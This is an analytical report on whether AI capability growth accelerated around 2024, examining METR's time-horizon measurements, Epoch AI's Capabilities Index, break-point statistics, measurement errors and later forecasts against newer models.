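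METR's formula fits a straight line through the flat stretch, and each model's estimate depends on its results on tasks of every length. The formula therefore still ranks and spaces the models well by ability, even though some of its horizon estimates in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian stress that this was not guaranteed. The match would have been worse if the curve had been further from a straight line.

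This makes the flat stretch an unlikely cause of the speed-up on METR's published chart. Multiplying ability by a constant and adding an offset doesn't change the date of a break or the ratio between the slopes on either side, so a break in the published horizons should also appear in the abilities. If METR used the corrected horizons, growth in 2024 could look even more sudden, because a small gain in ability would move a model past most of the flat stretch.

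Because the horizons span a wide range, an R² of 0.996 still allows a typical difference of roughly a quarter of a doubling. The horizon grew by 2.1 doublings in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1, so a difference that size at each end would change the estimated growth rate for that period but would not eliminate the growth.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay the same beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. Longer tasks could bring new stretches where difficulty barely rises with human time, or rises steeply. This matters for the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found with METR's newer tasks. If those tasks include a stretch where difficulty barely rises, horizons could grow quickly without a matching gain in ability.

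### Errors in human completion times

Moss warned that the intervals in that analysis were too narrow because it treated human completion times as known. ErnestScribbler addressed this problem in November 2026 by allowing for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had to estimate the time.

Adding this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times always changed by less than 10%.

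To see why horizons can change so much more than doubling times, suppose the recorded time for a task is related to its true time by:

recorded time = k × (true time)^γ

Here k is a constant error and γ describes how the error changes with task length. The same formula then applies to horizons, and taking logarithms gives:

log(recorded horizon) = log k + γ × log(true horizon)

If every task has the same percentage error, γ is 1, so the trend line changes height but not slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the old seven-month doubling time it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about eight months. Moss similarly estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, but that this would change forecasts by at most about a year.

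If the error grows with task length, γ differs from 1 and the measured slope changes. Suppose METR gave one-minute tasks to typical professionals but gave harder tasks to increasingly skilled people, who took 8 hours on tasks that would take a typical professional 16. The true times span 9.9 doublings but the recorded times only 8.9, so γ is about 0.9. A true doubling time of 4.0 months would appear as 4.4 months.

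ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the necessary data. If the bias exists, it makes growth look slower than it was.

Even then, the error would not necessarily create or hide a break. A constant γ multiplies the slopes before and after the break by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The size of the speed-up changes only if the error begins partway along the range of task lengths. For example, if METR used unusually skilled people only for tasks longer than an hour, the measurements would understate growth in 2025 but not in earlier years, so the true speed-up would be larger than measured.

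### The long tasks could still mislead

An error in the opposite direction could exaggerate the speed-up. Cunningham warned that METR's guessed times for the longest tasks might be systematically too long. If they are, the horizons of recent models are overestimated, while those of older models are unaffected.

An error in the long tasks alone could account for the speed-up in 2025, but it would have to be large. TH1.1 gives a doubling time of 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 197 days over the full period. For the true doubling time between these models to be 197 days, the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have to be about twice the true value, assuming the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is correct. A factor of two is within the typical difference between people that ErnestScribbler found. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but METR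 has measured human times for too few long tasks to rule it out.

Random errors in the guesses are a less likely explanation, because METR's adjustment for noise hardly changed the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. However, adding more random noise to the task lengths doesn't reveal a shared tendency to guess too high.

Failed human attempts probably don't explain the speed-up either. ErnestScribbler's corrections for them range from 28% to 47%. Applying the smallest to the oldest model and the largest to the newest would change the estimated growth between them by only 0.2 doublings. People fail more often on long tasks, so the correction would tend to make recent growth look slightly faster.

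Changing the definition of success has a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared AI with human reliability instead of a fixed 50% success rate. It defined the horizon as the task length at which a model and people have the same success rate. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People succeed less often on longer tasks, so the success rate a model has to match falls as its horizon grows. But METR's contractors sometimes gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which makes their success rate a poor measure of human ability.

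The 10% limit on changes in doubling times also gives stronger support for a speed-up in TH1.1 than in TH1. If the limit applies separately to the full period and to models since 2023, and the errors go in opposite directions, the TH1.1 doubling times of 197 and 131 days could become 177 and 144, which is still a clear speed-up. The TH1 doubling times of 196 and 165 days could become 176 and 182, which would eliminate the speed-up.

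### Which doubts remain

| Reanalysis | Doubt it reduces | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong test of two lines | The better fit of two lines depends on one or two models | A smooth acceleration or chance could produce the same result, and the date is uncertain |
| Nguyen and Fithian | METR's assumption about difficulty distorts the whole trend | Early evidence from 2024 comes mostly from the flat stretch, and longer tasks may behave differently |
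| ErnestScribbler | Uncertain human times make the long-run doubling time unreliable | Errors that affect only the longest tasks could change the recent rate |

The case for faster growth is stronger for 2025 than for 2024, because the models had left the flat stretch by then. However, the 2025 results depend more on long tasks whose human completion times were guessed. Timing several people of similar skill on a sample of those tasks would test the speed-up more directly than fitting more trend lines to the same data.

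## Epoch AI's tests for a break across several capability measures

A speed-up that appears only on METR's tasks could be a quirk of those tasks. Epoch AI has looked for the same change in other data, mainly its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI dates a break in the index to April 2024 and finds that growth has been almost twice as fast since then. But the estimate of the earlier growth rate depends on very few models, and the size of the speed-up depends on how the index defines its units.

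### Putting models on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. At first every model scores near zero, and soon every leading model scores near 100%, so few benchmarks can track progress on both sides of 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many of them with one formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

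| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if one model has been tested on both. One version of GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.15, their difficulties would be about 134 and 152. An older model that scored 50% on the competition and a newer one that scored 50% on FrontierMath would then have ECIs about 18 points apart, even if they had no benchmark in common.

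The founding paper estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, so the capability estimates have no built-in trend over time.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

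### How soon the method could detect a doubling of speed

The founding paper used simulated data to test how long it would take to detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. In its example settings, 600 models come out between 2020 and 2030, and the rate of capability growth doubles at the start of 2027. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty rises at a steady rate. The researchers added noise, estimated the models' capabilities from the simulated scores, and fitted two lines to the best models. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

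With moderate noise, Epoch AI's tests detected the doubling within two to three months if every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

But the method produced many false alarms. In simulations without any speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a speed-up by only about 2.6 (1 / 0.38). The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

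On real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the paper's threshold of two. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 reduced the speed-up to about 1.7 times and moved the break to mid-2024.

### The December 2025 analysis

Epoch AI examined the break more closely in December 2025. It started with 149 models released over the previous four years and kept only the 17 that had the highest ECI to date when they came out. It then tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last 10% of the period, and for each date fitted two lines that had to meet there.

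The best date was 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 1.85 times. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the data and repeated the fit:

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85× | 1.3× to 3.1× |
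| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two. Using two lines reduced the squared errors by about 42%, more than the 28% needed to lower the BIC with 17 points. Epoch AI calculated that the data favour two lines by a factor of 5.7. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single line would end up with odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

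The two-line fit had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resamples, and the lower AIC, which penalises extra parameters less, in 90%. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because a resample of 17 points drawn with replacement contains only about 11 different models, and a more flexible curve can fit the repeated points more closely. Epoch AI also didn't simulate steady growth to see how often a search over 5,000 dates would find an equally good break by chance.

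The slower early rate is the least certain part of the result. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the break, and four of those appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. The other two were GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which raised the record by 0.8 points almost a year later. Scores for the early models are also imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 115 to 133, which is wider than the gain from GPT-4 to o1.

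### A corner, a curve or a jump

Epoch AI noted that it had not compared the two lines with smoothly accelerating growth. Its published scores allow that comparison, so the table adds two fits to the same 17 models. One is a quadratic curve, and the other uses separate lines for models released before and after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

| Fit | BIC |
|---|---|
| One straight line | 50.4 |
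| Quadratic curve | 48.6 |
| Two lines that meet in April 2024 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines before and after September 2024 | 46.3 |

In the quadratic fit, growth rises gradually from about 6 points a year to 16. Its BIC is only 1.6 points worse than that of the two joined lines, which is too small a difference to rule out the quadratic fit. The separate lines do slightly better than the joined ones, although their BIC would rise to 49.1 if the September date counted as an extra parameter. The index is therefore stronger evidence that growth sped up than that it sped up on a particular date.

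The separate lines also help explain why Epoch AI's break comes five months before the first reasoning models. There is a jump of nearly five points between them in September 2024, which two joined lines can match only if the faster one begins earlier. The later separate line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one in October 2023. An April break is therefore compatible with a change that happened in September.

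### The same test on METR's data

Epoch AI also applied its test to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. It described this break as consistent with the one in the ECI, but the two are six months apart and the METR speed-up is about half as large. October also lies outside the 90% interval for the ECI break. Fits to METR's data by others had placed the break in spring 2024, so the choice of models and method can shift the estimated date by months.

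The growth rates match better than the dates. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year to 3.9 months. These are close to the seven and four months that METR's early results suggested. Some agreement is expected, because the conversion itself comes from comparing the two measures.

### Eight curves and four measures

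Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) replaced the search for a break with a contest between forecasts. A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, but its extra freedom doesn't help it predict models it hasn't seen. The study, published in April, used four measures:

| Measure | Source | First forecast made from |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022 | June 2024 |
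| METR's 50% time horizon | TH1.1, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 |
| Combined mathematics index | Individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Machine-learning programming tasks | January 2025 |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third could add a break if BIC favoured it. The other five accelerated smoothly. From mildest to most extreme, they were a line with a small logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

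Because the choice of models can affect the trend, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- It used only models that set a record when they came out.
- It used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- It recorded the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records.
- It drew straight lines between the records instead, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

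For each combination, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early data, forecast the following six months and measured the error. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. It had chosen the six-month forecast as the main test in advance, but also tested forecasts of the next data point and of the following three, nine and twelve months.

To test how robust the rankings were, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and counted a curve as competitive if it beat the top-ranked curve overall in at least 5% of these trials. It described this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

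Separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

Several of the smooth curves also forecast well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters for long forecasts because a quadratic and a hyperbola can give similar predictions for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

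The forecasting test is harder to pass by chance than a test of fit to past data, but it provides less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026, so most of the ECI forecasts share data. Separate lines also have an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI specifies which models belong to the faster group, a distinction it drew after seeing that reasoning models had done well.

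### Reasoning models and the rest

Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit in September 2026 with newer scores. ECI scores rose 14 points a year across 13 record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year across 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The comparison starts with GPT-4 and omits the sparse data from before 2023. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of growth at the non-reasoning rate.

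However, the older models did not improve steadily. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. A single line through both years gives an average of about 6 points a year, which hides this large change. In the second year, their growth was not far below the rate for reasoning models.

Two groups with steady but different growth rates are therefore a useful approximation, though Epoch AI warned that the division isn't clean. Around the same time, developers began using more compute when models answered questions and more reinforcement learning in training, and their models began to write out their reasoning.

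### WeirdML V2 and the limits of the data

WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures that showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line forecast its scores best. Epoch AI suggested that the test conditions might explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not emphasised this setting in recent reinforcement learning. If that explanation is right, growth did speed up on the other measures, but the improvement didn't carry over to all programming.

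The exception may also reflect a lack of data. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results for models from before the reasoning era, so a moderate change in slope would be hard to detect, and not finding an acceleration is weak evidence against one.

The other three measures also cover a narrow range of AI's abilities. They mostly test mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check, and said it lacked benchmarks from other fields that covered enough years.

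A high ECI also doesn't mean that a model can do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### The objection that the units are arbitrary

A faster rise in scores shows that progress has sped up only if a ten-point gain represents as much progress in 2025 as it did in 2022. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the scale is linear in this sense, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress.

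The forum essay *General capability* disputes this, arguing that benchmark results can show that one model is better than another, but that the size of the gap comes from the formula. Under the S-shaped curve, raising a score from 50% to 73% takes about the same gain in capability as raising it from 88% to 95%. The founding paper also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, under which the first gain is more than three times the second. The two versions fitted the data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for the line).

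The choice between these two curves matters less than this example implies, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. The essay accepts that the overall picture would look much the same with either curve. Its more basic objection is that the formula assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in the same order would be equally valid.

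Such a change could remove the break. If each point above the level of April 2024 counted for half as much, growth after the break would be 7.7 points a year, slightly below the 8.3 points before it. The models' ranking would stay the same. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, or comparing samples of models' work side by side, instead of reducing everything to one number.

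METR's time horizons offer a partial check on whether the ECI's scale is stretched, because METR measures the difficulty of many of its tasks directly, by timing people. In the founding paper, a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85. If the ECI alone had stretched the range that models passed through after April 2024, that relationship should bend there. The roughly straight line is some evidence that it doesn't, but the scatter could hide a modest bend, and the line could also look straight if both scales were stretched in the same place.

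### Whether an artefact could produce both breaks

*General capability* argues that the index may have come to give more weight to mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them tested these skills. If the weighting did shift, reasoning models would have pulled ahead partly because the test had changed.

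As evidence, the essay reports that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. They are about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI used to keep the estimates stable. WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, which fits the same explanation.

The proposed artefact in METR's data comes from the boundary between its very short SWAA tasks and its longer HCAST tasks. A long task may require a model to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on each step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement would therefore produce small gains on the short tasks and large gains on the long ones. In the essay's analysis, progress in the models' average score speeds up at about 25%, near the point where they have completed most SWAA tasks and start to make progress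 on HCAST.

The timing is strong evidence against this explanation for a break in 2024. In the scores Epoch AI published with its December analysis, GPT-3.5 averages 21% on METR's tasks and the first version of GPT-4 averages 36%. The best models had therefore passed the 25% mark by March 2023, when GPT-4 succeeded at 98% of the SWAA tasks. The artefact could make growth since 2023 look faster than earlier growth, but it could not make growth in 2025 look faster than growth in 2023 and 2024. METR's horizons also show this later speed-up, growing almost twice as fast from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 as from GPT-4 to o1.

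The possibility that an artefact caused the ECI break is harder to dismiss. Steeper slopes alone do not create a break, because the formula estimates each benchmark's slope separately and adjusts for it. The essay acknowledges this and offers a simpler possible explanation for the pattern. Most of the tested models are recent, so they score near the top of the older, easier benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks' slopes look shallow. An artefact would arise only if the newer benchmarks also measure a different mix of skills.

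That effect would have to be large to explain the whole speed-up. By November 2025, growth at 15.5 points a year had put the trend about 11 points above where the earlier rate would have taken it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model 170 points on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. This six-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the choice of benchmarks can change a model's score, but it suggests that a changing mix could more easily exaggerate the speed-up than create all of it.

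The founding paper's robustness checks do not settle whether the 2024 break is real. In 100 trials with randomly chosen benchmarks removed, the average growth rate stayed close to the original estimate, but the paper does not report whether the break survived. The researchers also found that models scored only slightly higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on others, and the difference was not statistically significant. That comparison did not test whether the gap had widened over time.

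A more direct test would re-estimate the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024. *General capability* does not run this test because the remaining data would be so sparse that noise could hide a real break. Many of the older benchmarks are also too easy to distinguish the models of 2025 from one another.

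## Whether later models followed the slower or the faster trend

People who proposed a break in 2024 had already seen the models that suggested it. In early 2025, METR's faster trend depended on about seven models. If two or three of them had scored high by luck, refitting the same data could not have corrected for it. The claim was not based on models released afterwards, so their results could contradict it. On METR's tasks, the time horizons of these later models have stayed much closer to a doubling every four months than to one every seven, although this was not clear until early 2026.

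### Two predictions from spring 2025

A fair test fixes both predictions before looking at the later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, was the best model METR had measured by the time of its first paper, and its horizon on TH1.1 is 60 minutes. Starting from there, the predictions are:

predicted horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(months since release / doubling time)

The two lines separate slowly. With doubling times of seven and four months, they differ by a factor of two only after about nine months, so models from spring 2025 can hardly tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 8.97 months:

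slow line: 60 × 2^(8.97 / 7) = 146 minutes

fast line: 60 × 2^(8.97 / 4) = 284 minutes

METR measured a task horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The faster trend's prediction is inside that interval, and the slower trend's is below it.

The older suite, TH1, gives a less decisive result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 56 minutes on it, so the slower trend predicts 136 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and the faster trend predicts 265. The measured horizon is 289 minutes, but its interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes both predictions. The interval is wide because TH1 has too few long tasks to measure the later model precisely. Growth between the two models is about fivefold on both suites.

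### Uncertainty in the starting point

Comparing a prediction with Claude Opus 4.5's interval ignores the uncertainty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which has an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. The horizon grew by 2.4 doublings between the two models. If the errors in the two measurements were independent, the 95% interval for that growth would be roughly 1.1 to 3.8 doublings. The slow line predicts 1.3 doublings, so this interval would not rule it out.

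Both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for growth would narrow to about 1.4 to 3.4 doublings, which just excludes the slow line. The true correlation is probably positive but imperfect, since the earlier model's horizon depends mostly on tasks of about an hour and the later one's on tasks of several hours. This single comparison therefore favours the fast line without ruling out the slow one.

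Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also already above the long-run trend. Starting from it raises both predictions, so later models need longer horizons to match the fast line. If the typical leading model of February 2025 had a horizon of 45 minutes, lines starting there would predict 109 and 213 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the measured 320 minutes would be well above both. The high starting point also keeps a one-time jump before February 2025 from being mistaken for faster growth afterwards.

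The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not affect the test either, because both lines start above 30 minutes.

### The later releases

The table extends both lines to later models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has only a TH1 estimate, so its predictions start from 56 minutes instead of 60.

| Model | Release | Slow line | Fast line | Measured horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
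| o3 | April 2025 | 71 min | 80 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 min | 153 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 min | 257 min | 173 min (81–411), TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 min | 284 min | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 h | 7.2 h | 12 h (5.3–66), interval extends above the 16-hour limit |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 3.8 h | 10 h | Near or above the 16-hour limit |
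| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 7.9 h | 37 h | About 40 h, TH2 |

The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. The table counts this as 40 hours. The row's two predictions are for 20 November 2026, when METR published the data. The model came out earlier, so both predictions should be somewhat lower.

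Claude Mythos Preview helps distinguish the two trends even without a precise measurement. The fast line reaches 16 hours in late June 2026 and the slow line in June 2027. METR added the model to the chart on 8 May 2026 and posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours the same day. Models therefore reached the top of the suite slightly ahead of the fast line and more than a year ahead of the slow one.

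The rows share tasks and a starting point, so they are not independent tests. Most of the listed models set records, and many unlisted models did worse. tdko noted a horizon of 39 minutes for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of what the slow line predicts on TH1. Both lines describe the best model available at a given time, so a weaker release is not evidence against either.

METR doesn't measure every strong model. On its dashboard, METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. If one of these had a longer horizon than every model on the chart, the true record was higher than the chart shows. Missing models can make growth look slower towards the end of the series, but they can't explain why the measured horizons are so far above the slow line.

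### When the answer became clear

For much of 2025, the results were also consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by a return to the old growth rate. On TH1, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, doubling every 8.1 months, which is slightly slower than the long-run trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had a horizon of 122 minutes, close to the 113 minutes expected on the slower trend.

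Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR added it to the chart on 19 December 2025. It was the first model to put the TH1 record clearly back on the faster trend, but the interval around its estimate was so wide that the slower trend remained possible. In January 2026, METR introduced TH1.1, which gave shorter doubling times, but in the same post it still described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

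The evidence for the faster trend became much stronger when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. The slower trend predicts a time horizon of 3.1 hours for this model. METR's interval starts at 5.3 hours, and so does the lowest of its alternative estimates, which uses only private tasks and adjusts for noise in task lengths. By May, when the task suite reached its limit, a doubling time of seven months since early 2025 was hard to defend.

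The result doesn't depend on starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If both lines start from o3 instead, so that the jump in April 2025 isn't counted as growth, the slow line predicts about 13 hours for November 2026 and the fast line about 56. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is three times the slow line's prediction and about 30% below the fast line's. The implied doubling time is 4.4 months, which is longer than the fast line's but much shorter than the slow line's seven months.

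This last comparison assumes that TH2 gives similar horizons to TH1.1. ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error inflated only GPT-6 Astra's horizon, the true horizon would be about 17 hours, roughly midway between the slow and fast predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time would then be about five months, which is still faster than the old trend, but a four-month doubling time would no longer fit well.

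### How two forecasters fared

Two people who followed these data closely published forecasts of growth between the slower and faster trends. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that year's doubling time of 135 days might reflect a one-time bump from o3. He predicted a doubling time of about 170 days (5.6 months) over the following two years. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028.

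Greenblatt's forecast was close at first. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on TH1.1, doubling every 170 days gives 334 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which measured 320. For Claude Opus 4.6 it gives 7.5 hours, which is within the measurement's uncertainty interval but below the central estimate of 12 hours. For November 2026 it gives 24 hours, compared with about 40 for GPT-6 Astra. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they will reach two working weeks around March 2027, about ten months earlier than Greenblatt expected.

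When Cotra made a forecast on 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

That was a small adjustment for a possible speed-up. Extending the four-month doubling trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a horizon of 53 hours, which is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast. The forecast therefore gave the faster trend less than a 20% chance of continuing through the year.

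On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. METR's data included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

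GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours falls between the two forecasts. The January median was too low, as Cotra had said. The revised guess now looks too high, at least for the models in METR's November data, because six more weeks of growth at the measured rate would raise the horizon to only about 52 hours. Cotra had extrapolated that guess from a single jump, from about five hours to twelve, measured near the top of the suite.

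### Slower growth on companies' own work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations like these greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. Naam compared them with the length of tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time in work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September 2026, converting the ECI into a time horizon gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times, when Naam compared the same models.

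The 26.7-hour figure is not a METR measurement. METR's first paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours, so the conversion may account for a factor of three or four, which still leaves a large gap.

Tasks that no model could complete could explain some of the rest, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model would have to complete 94% of the others. With the success curve METR typically finds, this alone would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter.

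A gap in level is also weak evidence about growth, because a horizon that is always 40 times shorter still doubles at the same rate. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. But over four months, the slower and faster trends diverge by only 35%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in most horizon estimates. A longer series of this kind could show whether the faster trend extends to work that companies need done.

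### Claims of a further speed-up in 2026

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 provide almost no information about the growth rate, because the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a factor of ten. The estimated horizon more than doubled in 73 days from the first model to the second, which would mean one doubling every two months and looked like another acceleration.

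In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

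The published time horizons don't show growth becoming twice as fast. If the horizon had doubled every two months after Claude Opus 4.5, instead of every four, it would have reached about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, by 20 November 2026. Continued four-month doubling would give 42 hours, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra achieved. If that model came out two months before METR published its data, the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5 would be 3.4 months. That is consistent with a modest speed-up near the bottom of METR's interval, but not with a sustained twofold one among the public models METR measured.

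Unreleased models may account for part of the disagreement. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos with no change in growth rate, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. But companies may have kept their best models private for longer in 2026 than in 2024. If so, adding internal models only at the end of the series would make growth look faster than it was.

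The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered another way to reconcile the results. Responding to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger separated the ECI scores of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the overall frontier's rate of improvement did not double twice.

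As a hypothetical example, suppose one company speeds up from 8 points a year to 16 in 2024 and takes the lead, and another speeds up from 9 to 18 in late 2025 and overtakes it. The second company's rate of progress has doubled, but the frontier's growth rate has risen only from 16 to 18. Similarly, METR's finding about Anthropic could be correct even if the frontier's growth rate barely changed.

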